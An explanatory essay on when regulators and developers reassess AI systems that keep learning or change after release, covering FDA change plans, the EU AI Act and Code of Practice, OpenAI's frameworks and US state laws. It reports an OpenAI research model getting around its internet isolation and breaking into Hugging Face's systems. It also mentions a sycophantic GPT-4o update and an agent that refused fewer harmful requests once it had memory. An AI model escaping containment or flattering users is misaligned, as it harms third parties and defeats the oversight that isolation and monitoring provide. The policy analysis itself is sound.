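The FDA reviews the plan as part of the manufacturer's application to sell the device. If the FDA authorises the plan, the manufacturer can make the planned changes without applying again for each one. Manufacturers can submit such a plan for devices that resemble one already on sale, new kinds of device with low or moderate risk, and high-risk devices that need full approval.

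The guidance covers changes that software makes automatically and changes that people make and review. The plan should specify which kind each change is, and whether it will be the same on every device or may differ between sites. In principle, a plan could therefore cover both centralised and decentralised learning.

The protocol is the main practical obstacle, because automatic updates require the manufacturer to design tests in advance that software can run and score without human help. This is feasible for the triage tool if the hospital finds out within a day or two which patients deteriorated, but not for the blood test, with its 30-month wait for a diagnosis. Decentralised learning makes the problem worse, since every hospital would need enough confirmed cases of its own.

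The ordinary rules apply to any change outside the plan. The manufacturer needs to apply again if the change could significantly affect safety or effectiveness, or if it is a major change to what the device is for. Adding photographs of patients to the triage tool's inputs would be outside the plan in the table, as would using the tool for children if the FDA had authorised it for adults. A planned change can also fall outside the plan if the manufacturer doesn't follow the protocol, for example by skipping a test. The guidance includes a flowchart and example scenarios to help manufacturers decide (Brown and Szewczyk, 2025, *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices*).

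A plan works best for changes whose effects the manufacturer can foresee. Cursor's Composer learned to issue broken tool calls as a side effect of a routine update, and no sensible plan would have listed that as an intended change. The protocol would have stopped it only if one of the tests measured broken calls. Pre-approval therefore depends on the manufacturer's tests, just as any other series of small updates does, but it has the advantage that the FDA has examined those tests beforehand.

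It is unclear how many devices on the US market have a plan, or whether any of them learns continuously. Canada's regulator had not authorised any continuously learning medical device by 2022. Only a small share of FDA-approved AI devices have reported updates, which also suggests that makers of medical software have been cautious. Plans may be useful mainly for occasional updates that people supervise, at least for the next few years.

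The FDA's approach also sets no date for reassessing the device. If the triage tool passes its tests every month, the manufacturer can keep updating it under the same plan for years. That is efficient if the tests remain suitable, but if the hospital's patients change or researchers find a fault in the training method, the manufacturer could keep following a protocol that no longer measures the right things.

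### What counts as a substantial modification in the EU

The AI Act imposes its strictest product requirements on high-risk systems. These include AI used as a safety component in certain regulated products, and AI for listed purposes in areas such as employment, education and critical infrastructure. The provider, usually the developer, must carry out or obtain a conformity assessment before selling such a system.

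Under Article 3(23), a change after release is a substantial modification if the provider did not foresee or plan it in the initial conformity assessment, and it either affects the system's compliance with the high-risk requirements or modifies the purpose for which the provider assessed the system. An unplanned change to the colour of a button is not a substantial modification, because it affects neither compliance nor purpose. A planned change in accuracy is not one either, if it stays within the limits that the provider assessed.

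The requirements cover risk management, data, documentation, transparency, human oversight, accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. Article 15 mentions data poisoning and adversarial examples. It also requires developers of systems that keep learning to reduce the risk that biased outputs will feed into later operation. An unplanned update that made a system easier to poison could therefore be a substantial modification even if the system's accuracy stayed the same.

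The word "affected" is awkwardly broad, because an update that makes a system more accurate also affects how well it meets the accuracy requirement. CERRE suggests concentrating on new or greater risks and on significant changes in performance, bias, robustness or interpretability. That seems sensible, because providers would make fewer improvements if each one required a new assessment.

Under Article 3(12), a system's intended purpose includes the specific context and conditions of use that the provider describes. If the cleaning robot's instructions specify offices, using it in a nursery changes its intended purpose even though its software is the same. But if a pandemic changes a hospital's patients and the sepsis alarm becomes less accurate, that would not count as a substantial modification, because the hospital still uses the alarm for the same purpose and nobody has modified it.

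Under Article 43(4), a substantially modified system needs a new conformity assessment, but this may not require a full retest. CERRE points to the Blue Guide, the European Commission's handbook on product rules, under which a company need not repeat tests on aspects that the modification did not affect. For example, a modification that changes only how a tool ranks older patients might require new accuracy tests but no new review of its instructions. If a system learns by updating its parameters, it is harder to show which aspects an update did not change, because training on one task can change behaviour on others.

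### The exception for planned learning

Article 43(4) also makes an exception for systems that keep learning after release. Changes to the system and its performance do not count as a substantial modification if the provider determined them at the initial conformity assessment and described them in the technical documentation. This is close to the FDA's approach. CERRE stresses that the learning must stay within the limits the provider set in its risk assessment.

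A provider cannot predict exactly what a system will learn from future data, but it can set limits on the result. Suppose the triage tool's documentation allows monthly learning as long as the tool recognises at least 90% of urgent patients, both overall and among those over 75. If learning raises the overall figure from 92% to 94% but lowers the figure for older patients to 87%, the tool has left its planned range, even though the overall figure alone would suggest an improvement.

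Vague wording would weaken the exception, because a provider could write that its tool "adapts to local patients" and later argue that it had foreseen almost anything. As CERRE notes, providers can choose how broadly to define the initial assessment, which determines who has to do the work later. A broader assessment requires more testing at the start and costs the provider more. However, it leaves fewer changes that need reassessment, and customers are less likely to make a change that nobody has assessed.

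In the US, the FDA reviews a plan before the manufacturer can use it. In the EU, providers carry out the conformity assessment themselves for most of the uses the Act lists, including recruitment. A company may therefore write its own learning plan, decide that the plan is adequate, and later decide whether a change stayed within it. Market surveillance authorities can challenge those decisions, but only after the product is in use.

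### Monitoring, certificates and start dates

Post-market monitoring has to cover much of what the definition of substantial modification leaves out. Article 3(25) defines it as collecting and reviewing experience from a system's use to identify any need for immediate corrective or preventive action. Article 72 requires providers of high-risk systems to do this throughout a system's lifetime and to check that it still complies with the Act. A provider whose sepsis alarm failed during a pandemic would have to respond even if nobody had modified the alarm.

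The Act's definition refers to experience from use, whereas the Future of Life Institute wanted producers to read new safety research as well. If a study finds a fault in a training technique but no customer has reported a problem, a provider could argue that its monitoring has found nothing. An authority could reply that the Act separately requires the provider to keep a risk management process up to date, but that duty is less directly tied to research than the institute's proposal.

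Neither Article 72 nor the rules on substantial modification specifies how often a provider should retest a system. The Act does set one fixed limit, on certificates issued by an independent assessor, called a notified body. Under Article 44, these certificates last at most five years for AI in regulated products and four years for the other high-risk uses. The notified body can renew them after a reassessment. A provider that assesses its own recruitment tool has no such certificate, so the limit does not apply.

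A tool that learned monthly could also go through 60 versions on one five-year certificate, and one that changed as fast as Composer could go through more than 8,700. The time limit depends on the product's legal category, not on how often the product changes.

These duties do not apply yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed them because technical standards and national arrangements for conformity assessment were late. They will apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses that the Act lists, such as recruitment, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in regulated products, according to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (July 2026).

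The Commission has also promised guidelines on substantial modification, but CERRE described them in June 2026 as still to come. Providers need them well before the start dates, because the initial assessment determines which later changes count as planned.

### A recruitment tool that keeps changing

CERRE uses the earlier example of the retailer's recruitment tool to show how much the guidelines have to settle. The vendor has assessed the tool for ranking applicants for entry-level shop jobs. The retailer's personnel department then gives it a new purpose (evaluating existing staff for promotion), new kinds of data (attendance records and performance reviews) and a new function (analysing applicants' videos). CERRE considers this likely to be a substantial modification, unless the vendor's assessment anticipated the changes.

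The case is less clear when the retailer or the vendor makes only one change. The table lists arguments on each side for four variants.

| Change | Argument that it is routine | Argument that it is substantial |
|---|---|---|
| The retailer uses the tool for all the jobs it advertises | It still ranks outside applicants, with the same software | The vendor assessed it only for entry-level shop jobs |
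| The retailer retrains it on the latest twelve months of applications | The data are of the same kind as before | Accuracy may shift between groups of applicants |
| The retailer changes the scoring weights and lowers the shortlist cut-off | It uses settings that the vendor provided | Different people now get interviews |
| The vendor replaces the underlying general-purpose model | The tool has the same purpose and functions | Its accuracy changes significantly |

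Retraining on the latest twelve months of data can change the tool substantially, even though it looks like maintenance. If the retailer retrains every month, each update replaces about a twelfth of the training data, and after a year none of the original data remain. The tool may also be learning partly from its own past choices, if the records show success only for people it shortlisted. The vendor could plan for this by setting accuracy limits for each group of applicants and requiring the retailer to check them after every update.

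Lowering the cut-off score can change a system's effects even when its code and training data stay the same. If 100 applicants under 40 and 100 older applicants apply, and the cut-off is 70, the tool shortlists 40 of the younger group and 30 of the older group for interview, so an older applicant is 75% as likely to be shortlisted as a younger one. With a cut-off of 60, it shortlists 60 and 36, and that figure falls to 60%. A department that lowered the cut-off to be more generous might not notice that it had widened the gap between the groups.

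The vendor's new model poses a different problem, even if a test shows that the tool's rankings are more accurate overall. The retailer may have chosen its cut-off and human review procedure to suit the old model's errors. If the new model makes fewer mistakes but attaches more confidence to all of its scores, staff may stop questioning the ones that are wrong.

Vendors often test an update by giving it to a random share of users and comparing the results. CERRE points out that such a trial could be described either as research on the new version or as deployment of a modified system. The Act exempts research and testing before release, but not testing in real-world conditions. A separate procedure allows real-world trials of high-risk systems with safeguards such as a testing plan and informed consent. A vendor that used neither the exemption nor this procedure could trigger a new conformity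 assessment by running an ordinary trial on job applicants.

Responsibility also depends on the answer. If the retailer makes a substantial modification, it becomes the provider of the modified system and has to arrange the new assessment. The original vendor must then supply information and reasonable technical access, unless it had clearly ruled out changing its system into a high-risk one. That exception could hardly apply to a vendor whose tool was already sold as high-risk. According to CERRE, the Act does not appear to require the retailer to tell the vendor about the modification. The vendor could therefore keep monitoring its product without knowing that one customer's copy now evaluates staff for promotion.

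CERRE wants the Commission's guidelines to include general criteria, examples of changes that do and do not count, and measurable thresholds where practical. It also wants them to cover changes outside the model, such as new tools, weaker filters or less human oversight. Guidance on medical software already gives examples of this kind. The Commission's draft guidance on the EU's Cyber Resilience Act, which covers the security of digital products, adds a test that would suit poisoning. The test is whether an update allows new kinds of attack, or makes a known risk more likely or more serious.

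### Checking whether small updates add up

CERRE suggests that the Commission's AI Office consider a periodic check on whether a series of small updates amounts to a substantial modification. It does not propose an interval.

The check would address the cumulative losses described earlier by comparing the current system with the one its provider originally assessed. It could consider every part of the system as well as its test results.

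The main objection, which CERRE itself raises, is the extra burden on companies. Frequent updates are normal in software development, and a strict rule could discourage providers from fixing faults. CERRE has an interest here, since its members include technology companies, and Apple, Booking.com and Microsoft were among those that supported or contributed to the series of papers, though the author alone is responsible for the paper's views. The objection is still reasonable, because applicants are worse off if a vendor leaves a biased tool unchanged to avoid paperwork.

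The burden depends on what the check involves. Suppose each monthly update to the recruitment tool widens the gap between younger and older applicants by half a percentage point, starting from zero, and the vendor's original assessment allowed at most four points. The gap reaches that limit after eight months. A quarterly check would find the problem in month nine, when the gap is four and a half points, and an annual check would find it in month twelve, when the gap is six points.

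Most of this work can be automated. If rerunning a fixed set of tests costs €500, comparing every monthly version with the original costs €6,000 a year. A full reassessment at €50,000 would be needed only when the gap exceeded the limit. The vendor would still need enough test cases with reliable answers, but it should have those anyway to approve its updates.

Automatic comparisons would miss changes that don't appear in the test results. In the same year, the vendor might replace the underlying model, the retailer might adjust the weights, and the personnel department might cut the time its staff spend reviewing each shortlist from ten minutes to two. Each change could be defensible, and the three parties might not know about each other's changes. A person who reviewed the whole arrangement every year would be more likely to notice that nobody was seriously checking the tool's decisions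 any more.

For such a review to work, one organisation has to be responsible for it, and the others have to tell that organisation about their changes. The retailer is probably best placed to take responsibility for a tool on its own premises, because it can see how its staff use the results. A small retailer would need a simple list of changes from the vendor, but CERRE notes that the Act provides little guidance on how companies should notify one another.

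### What the three approaches do with the four variables

None of these approaches combines the institute's four variables or uses any of them to set a reassessment interval. For example, none requires earlier reassessment for a device that learns from ten times as much data as a competitor's. They mostly treat a variable as a limit on what a system may do or as something to monitor.

Freezing and pre-approval could still be combined with scheduled reassessment. A regulator could keep the most dangerous functions frozen, approve a plan with measurable limits for the rest, and set a date to check whether the plan and its tests are still suitable. The date could be earlier for a product that learns quickly or that outsiders can easily influence. The table shows how far current practice is from this combined approach.

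| Variable | Freezing in aviation | Pre-approval by the FDA | Re-certification under the EU AI Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amount of learning | EASA does not permit learning in operation, and each new version needs its own safety evidence | The plan limits the kinds of change, whatever the volume of data | Matters only if learning goes beyond the changes that the provider planned |
| Departure from training conditions | Operators and manufacturers monitor for it in service | A major change of use needs a new submission, and the plan can cover retraining on new patients | A new purpose or context can require reassessment, while monitoring covers other shifts |
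| Manipulation and malicious use | Part of monitoring and security, with no effect on timing | Not one of the plan's three parts | An unplanned change that weakens security can require reassessment |
| New research findings | The FAA can order action on an unsafe design, but there is no regular review of AI research | No set role in the plan | No reassessment unless the system changes, though the provider may have to correct a fault |
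| Interval between reassessments | None, though the FAA mentions recurrent certification for learning systems | None | None for systems that providers assess themselves, and at most four or five years for certificates from notified bodies |

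## Schedules and triggers for general-purpose models

The retailer's recruitment tool has a stated purpose, so an assessor can judge whether a change takes it beyond that purpose. A general-purpose model has no single purpose against which to judge a change. It may summarise contracts and debug programs, and its developer cannot list every use in advance.

CERRE describes a company that licenses a general assistant for all its employees. HR staff still rank job applicants by hand, but they use the assistant to summarise CVs, and some ask it to compare candidates' skills. It is unclear whether this use turns the assistant into a high-risk recruitment system under the AI Act. If so, many ordinary customers would take on a provider's duties. Otherwise, the assistant can affect who gets an interview even though nobody has assessed it for that use.

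The assistant's purpose is even harder to determine once a developer gives it tools and lets it plan its own work, because it may then perform a hiring task that nobody deployed it for. Under the Act, a company that changes a system's purpose to a high-risk one becomes its provider. CERRE considers this rule ill-suited to an agent whose purpose emerges from its own behaviour.

Rules for the most capable general-purpose models deal mainly with dangerous abilities, such as helping someone attack a computer network or make a biological weapon, regardless of why the customer bought the model.

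### Early proposals

*Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023) proposed an early version of such rules. Developers would repeat a risk assessment if they discovered significant information about a model's capabilities after release, and update its safeguards to match. The reasoning also applies to frozen models, because people find new ways to improve a model's performance after its release.

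A rule that depends on new information works only if somebody is looking for it. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, a comparison of developers' policies by a non-profit that evaluates AI models, lists the timing and frequency of evaluations among the elements they share. Developers' early policies also set fixed amounts of change after which a model should be evaluated again. Google DeepMind's first Frontier Safety Framework, of May 2024, aimed for an evaluation after every sixfold increase in effective compute (computing power adjusted for more efficient methods) and after every three months of progress in fine-tuning. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy of October 2024 used a fourfold increase, or six months' worth of fine-tuning and other improvements. Both companies have since revised their policies.

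Compute thresholds and time limits respond to different kinds of change. Suppose a developer updates a released model every week, and each update uses 0.01% of the computing power used in the original training. After a year the total has grown by about 0.5%, so at that rate the model would not come near a fourfold or sixfold threshold. Over the same year, the time limits would prompt two evaluations under Anthropic's rule and four under Google DeepMind's.

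The European Commission also uses compute to decide when a company that modifies someone else's model becomes the provider of a new one. Its guidelines set an indicative threshold of one third of the compute used to train the original model (Endal, Vcric and colleagues, 2025, *Modifying AI Under the EU AI Act*). A company that used 0.01% of the original compute each week to modify the model would take about 64 years to reach that threshold. The underlying criterion is whether the modification significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk, so a modification that uses less compute could still count. But Endal and colleagues report that the Commission expects few companies to become providers this way.

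### The EU Code of Practice

The European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, part of its Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, contains the most detailed schedule now in use. The Code is a voluntary way to comply with the AI Act's compulsory duties. The Commission can enforce those duties from 2 August 2026, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025). The chapter covers models with "systemic risk", which the Act presumes for any model trained with more than 10²⁵ basic calculations.

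A developer that signs the Code carries out a full assessment before putting such a model on the market. Throughout the model's life, it also runs lighter evaluations, such as automated tests, at trigger points that it chooses and justifies. These points can depend on time, training compute, the stage of development, who has access, the computing power spent on each answer, or the model's affordances (the actions its tools, permissions and connections make possible).

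The developer gives the EU's AI Office a Model Report explaining why it considers the risks acceptable. It has to repeat the full assessment and update the report if it has reasonable grounds to believe that something has materially undermined that explanation. The chapter's examples are:

- a condition that the developer had itself listed as one that would invalidate its explanation;
- a material change in the model's capabilities, propensities or affordances, for instance through further training, new tools or more computing power per answer;
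- a material change in how people use the model or build it into other systems;
- a serious incident or near miss involving this model or a similar one;
- developments suggesting that the original assessment was inaccurate, including much better evaluation methods.

The last example gives new research a role it doesn't have in most product rules. A developer that deliberately changes its model must finish the assessment before customers receive the change. Otherwise, it has "a reasonable amount of time" to finish.

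Under the chapter, a developer also sends an updated report on its most capable models at least every six months. The report is based on another full assessment, although the developer can reuse the parts that are still valid. It can skip the update if the model's capabilities, propensities and affordances have not changed, if it will release a more capable model in less than a month, or if the model counts as similarly safe to, or safer than, one it has already assessed. *The EU Code of Practice*, a talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI, illustrates the last exception with Anthropic's models. If the company demonstrates that its large model, Opus, is safe and applies similar safeguards to the smaller Sonnet and Haiku, it has little more to do for those two.

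The developer also reviews its whole safety framework once a year, or sooner if there is evidence of a problem. This review covers the developer's procedures and whether staff followed them, so it may not include new tests on any model.

### OpenAI's framework and two American laws

OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, from May 2026, publicly summarizes how the company follows the Code. Every six months, OpenAI decides whether to update the report on its most capable models. Its exceptions resemble the Code's, but one is wider. The Code waives the update only if capabilities, propensities and affordances are all unchanged, whereas OpenAI considers it unnecessary if the model's capabilities "have not materially changed". Under that wording, OpenAI might not need to make the six-month update for a model that had started flattering its users or gained access to their bank accounts, as long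 as its capabilities were the same.

OpenAI treats further training, serious incidents, and changes in use or integration that materially increase risk as separate reasons to update the report. But under its framework, the company "may from time to time" run the lighter evaluations, for example when it releases an updated model, whereas the Code commits developers to running them.

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* sets thresholds for dangerous capabilities. OpenAI does not release a model that reaches the High threshold until safeguards sufficiently reduce the risk, and a model that reaches Critical also needs safeguards during development. These thresholds determine how the company responds to a dangerous capability, but someone must first test the model to find out whether it has crossed one.

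The *Frontier Governance Framework* also serves as OpenAI's published framework under California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier AI Act. That law requires a developer to publish a report when it releases a new frontier model or a substantially modified version of an existing one. Large developers explain in their frameworks how they decide whether a modification is substantial, so they largely set the threshold themselves. They review their frameworks every year. The law's shortest interval is three months, unless the developer sets another reasonable schedule. That interval applies to summaries of the catastrophic risks from a developer's internal use of its models, and the law has no equivalent requirement for products already on sale.

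New York's RAISE Act, signed in December 2025 and due to take effect at the start of 2027, also relies on published frameworks with a yearly review. It gives developers 72 hours to report a serious safety incident. Neither law sets a date for retesting a released model.

### Two test cases

Suppose a developer releases an assistant in January and never retrains its weights. In March the assistant gains access to users' email, and in June the ability to make payments. Each user's memory store grows all year. A second developer releases a similar assistant with no memory, but retrains its weights every week on users' ratings. The table shows when each rule would require or prompt a new assessment, assuming both assistants use their developer's most capable model.

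| Rule | How it measures change | Growing memory and tools | Weekly updates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early compute thresholds | Four or six times the effective compute | Never | Never |
| Early time thresholds | Three or six months of fine-tuning progress | Unclear, since nobody fine-tunes the model | Two to four times a year |
| EU Code, event triggers | Material damage to the case for accepting the risk | Before each major tool, but for memory only if the developer detects an effect | Whenever the developer recognises a material change |
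| EU Code, fixed interval | Six months since the last report | In December, unless nothing has changed since June | Every six months, unless a successor is about to appear |
| OpenAI's framework | Material change in capabilities or risk | When a new connection materially increases risk | Possibly a light evaluation at each release |
| SB 53 | Substantial modification, as the developer defines it | Possibly for payments | Only for updates that the developer considers substantial |

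### When memory and tools grow

The new tools are the easier part of the first case, because the Code gives additional tools as an example of a material change and the developer adds them deliberately. The developer should therefore complete a full assessment before letting the assistant make payments.

An assistant's memory grows without anyone deciding to release it, so this growth triggers an assessment only if the developer has grounds to believe that the assistant's behaviour has changed. The developer is unlikely to have such grounds unless it tests copies with accumulated memories. For example, the coding agent refused far fewer harmful requests once it had a memory of past strategies. A developer that tested only fresh copies of such an agent could report in good faith that nothing had changed.

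The fixed interval may not help either. The June assessment for payments restarts the six-month interval, so the next report is due in December. The developer adds no tools before then. If the developer tests fresh copies and finds the same capabilities and propensities as in June, it can skip the report under the first exception, even though its users' assistants have accumulated another six months of notes.

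Some of what a system accumulates is also hard to place in the Code's categories. Pacchiardi and colleagues distinguish a system's factual knowledge, such as a memorised API key (a password that one program uses to access another) or a customer's billing record, from its capabilities, propensities and affordances. Storing a key doesn't make an assistant more skilled or more reckless, but it lets an attacker who tricks the assistant do more damage. It is unclear from the Code's text whether the key counts as an affordance, but a cautious developer would treat it as one because it gives the assistant access to another service.

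Replacing the model doesn't clear the memory. If the developer releases a more capable model the following January and moves its users over, the new model may start with a year of its predecessor's notes. The Code requires a full assessment before that release, and its recitals mention the software around a model as something to consider. But an assessment run with empty memories would miss how the new model behaves for existing users.

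Responsibility becomes less clear if another company builds the memory and tools. Endal and colleagues describe a business that sells chatbots based on OpenAI's GPT-4, adding its own instructions and giving them access to customers' internal documents. The business concluded that it was not the provider of a general-purpose model because its changes were too limited to alter the model's risk. That seems right for simple document search. But a company could use the same reasoning to justify adding a year of memory and a payment tool, since neither would use any training compute. OpenAI might never see what its model had remembered.

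### When the weights change every week

In the second case, as with medical software, each update may be immaterial on its own even when the updates add up to a material change. Suppose the model's refusal rate for dangerous requests falls by 0.2 percentage points a week, and its developer treats a fall of three points as material. The developer will never find a material change if it compares each version with the previous one, but will find one in week 15 if it compares each version with the one in its last report. The Code doesn't name a reference version, but its test is whether the explanation in the report still holds, so a developer should compare each new version with the one the report described.

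If the developer makes the wrong comparison, the six-month interval limits the damage, because a full assessment at that point should detect the 5.2-point fall in the refusal rate.

A sudden change in an area that nobody tests is harder to catch. A developer in OpenAI's position before the sycophantic GPT-4o update could apply the Code's triggers carefully and still conclude that the change was not material. In that case, users' complaints revealed the problem sooner than reassessment at any practical interval would have.

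Reports would also lag behind the product. A developer has five business days after confirming an updated report to give it to the AI Office, and sometimes up to 15 if it supplies an interim report first. By the time officials open the report, customers may be using a version one to three weeks newer. A report on such a product would be more useful if, in addition to the results for one version, it described how each update works, including the feedback, filters, rewards and release tests.

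The Code addresses the risk that a system learns from its own tests. Developers must give independent evaluators free access to their most capable models, and may not train on the inputs or outputs from those tests without permission. For a product that trains on its users' sessions, this ban works only if the developer can separate the evaluators' sessions from everyone else's before each update.

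### OpenAI's reviews between stages

In July 2026, during an internal cybersecurity evaluation, an OpenAI research model got around the controls that kept it off the internet and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on 18 November, sets out the company's stricter process. A model passes through three stages (research, use by staff and release to customers), and a safety review examines the model and its safeguards before each move to the next stage. The Japanese news report *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (日本時事新聞, 2026) describes the process in detail.

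During research, OpenAI keeps the model in an isolated environment without internet access, because the company doesn't yet think it can rely on alignment alone to prevent harm. Before staff use the model outside that environment, OpenAI tests whether it tries to get around restrictions, and replays records of past coding work to see how it tends to behave. Staff then use the model where it can reach the internet, the company's Slack messages and its source code. Before releasing its most capable models, OpenAI adds tests by outside evaluators.

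The move to staff use requires a review because the model gains access to more systems, whether or not its weights have changed since the last test. The same reasoning would support a review before a released assistant gains access to bank accounts. But the process has no stage after release, so OpenAI would have to rely on monitoring to notice a change in an assistant whose memory grows for a year. According to EconoTimes' *OpenAI tightens model safeguards after security incident* (2026), the company now monitors its models across most internal and external uses. That monitoring could supply the evidence for an early reassessment if someone looks for gradual changes as well as individual dangerous acts.

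The review process doesn't suit weekly updates well. OpenAI would need two reviews a week, or 104 a year, if every update counted as a new model, and none if the updates counted as the same model. The most workable arrangement is probably for one review to approve a series of updates within measured limits, much like a predetermined change plan for a medical device.

OpenAI considers it responsible to train frontier models only in an isolated environment without internet access. A model that changed its own weights while serving customers would not meet this condition. It could still learn from use, with a delay, if the developer collected customer feedback, trained on it in isolation and released the result after testing, as Cursor does in batches with Composer.

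OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (September 2026) argues for requiring structured safety documentation before any frontier reinforcement learning run continues. For a model that learns from ratings every week, this could mean new documentation for each update or one document covering many. OpenAI may not yet have decided which, since it says it is still working towards full safety cases, which are evidence-based arguments about risk.

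### The case for and against mandatory intervals

Event triggers leave most of the judgement to the developer, which decides whether a change is material and bears the cost and delay of a full assessment if it is. A fixed date requires the developer to reassess the system even when nobody suspects a problem, which is the most likely way to discover a slow change in assistants with long memories. Anderljung and colleagues doubted for similar reasons that self-regulation would be enough, and discussed giving a public authority the power to penalise companies.

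The main objection is that assessments take too much staff time. If a full assessment takes a team six weeks, assessing one model every six months takes 12 weeks of the team's year, and assessing it every three months takes 24. The team would spend some of that time on models that had barely changed, when it could have been investigating an incident.

Regulators have limited capacity too. The experts who led the drafting of the Code's safety chapter assumed it would apply to between 5 and 15 companies. If each company had one top model, the AI Office would receive 10 to 30 six-monthly reports a year. But the experts warned that hundreds of models could pass the Act's compute threshold within a few years. If 200 models each needed two reports a year, the office would receive between one and two every working day. The experts wanted the Commission to update the threshold and supported expanding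 the office's AI safety unit to 100 staff.

Fixed assessment dates can also give false assurance. A customer who reads a report from the end of June may still trust it at the end of November, after more than 20 weekly updates. A developer may put off investigating an odd result because the next assessment is only a month away. If every assessment uses fresh copies of the system, without accumulated memory, more frequent assessments will not show how memory affects behaviour.

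These objections are stronger against a short interval for every model than against having any interval at all. The Code avoids some of the wasted work by letting developers skip a report when a model hasn't changed. This exception would be safer if developers first had to test copies with realistic memories. The exception for an imminent successor is harder to justify if millions of people will keep using the older model, since releasing a successor doesn't make the older one safer. A light automated comparison every three months could determine whether a full assessment is needed, as with the recruitment tool.
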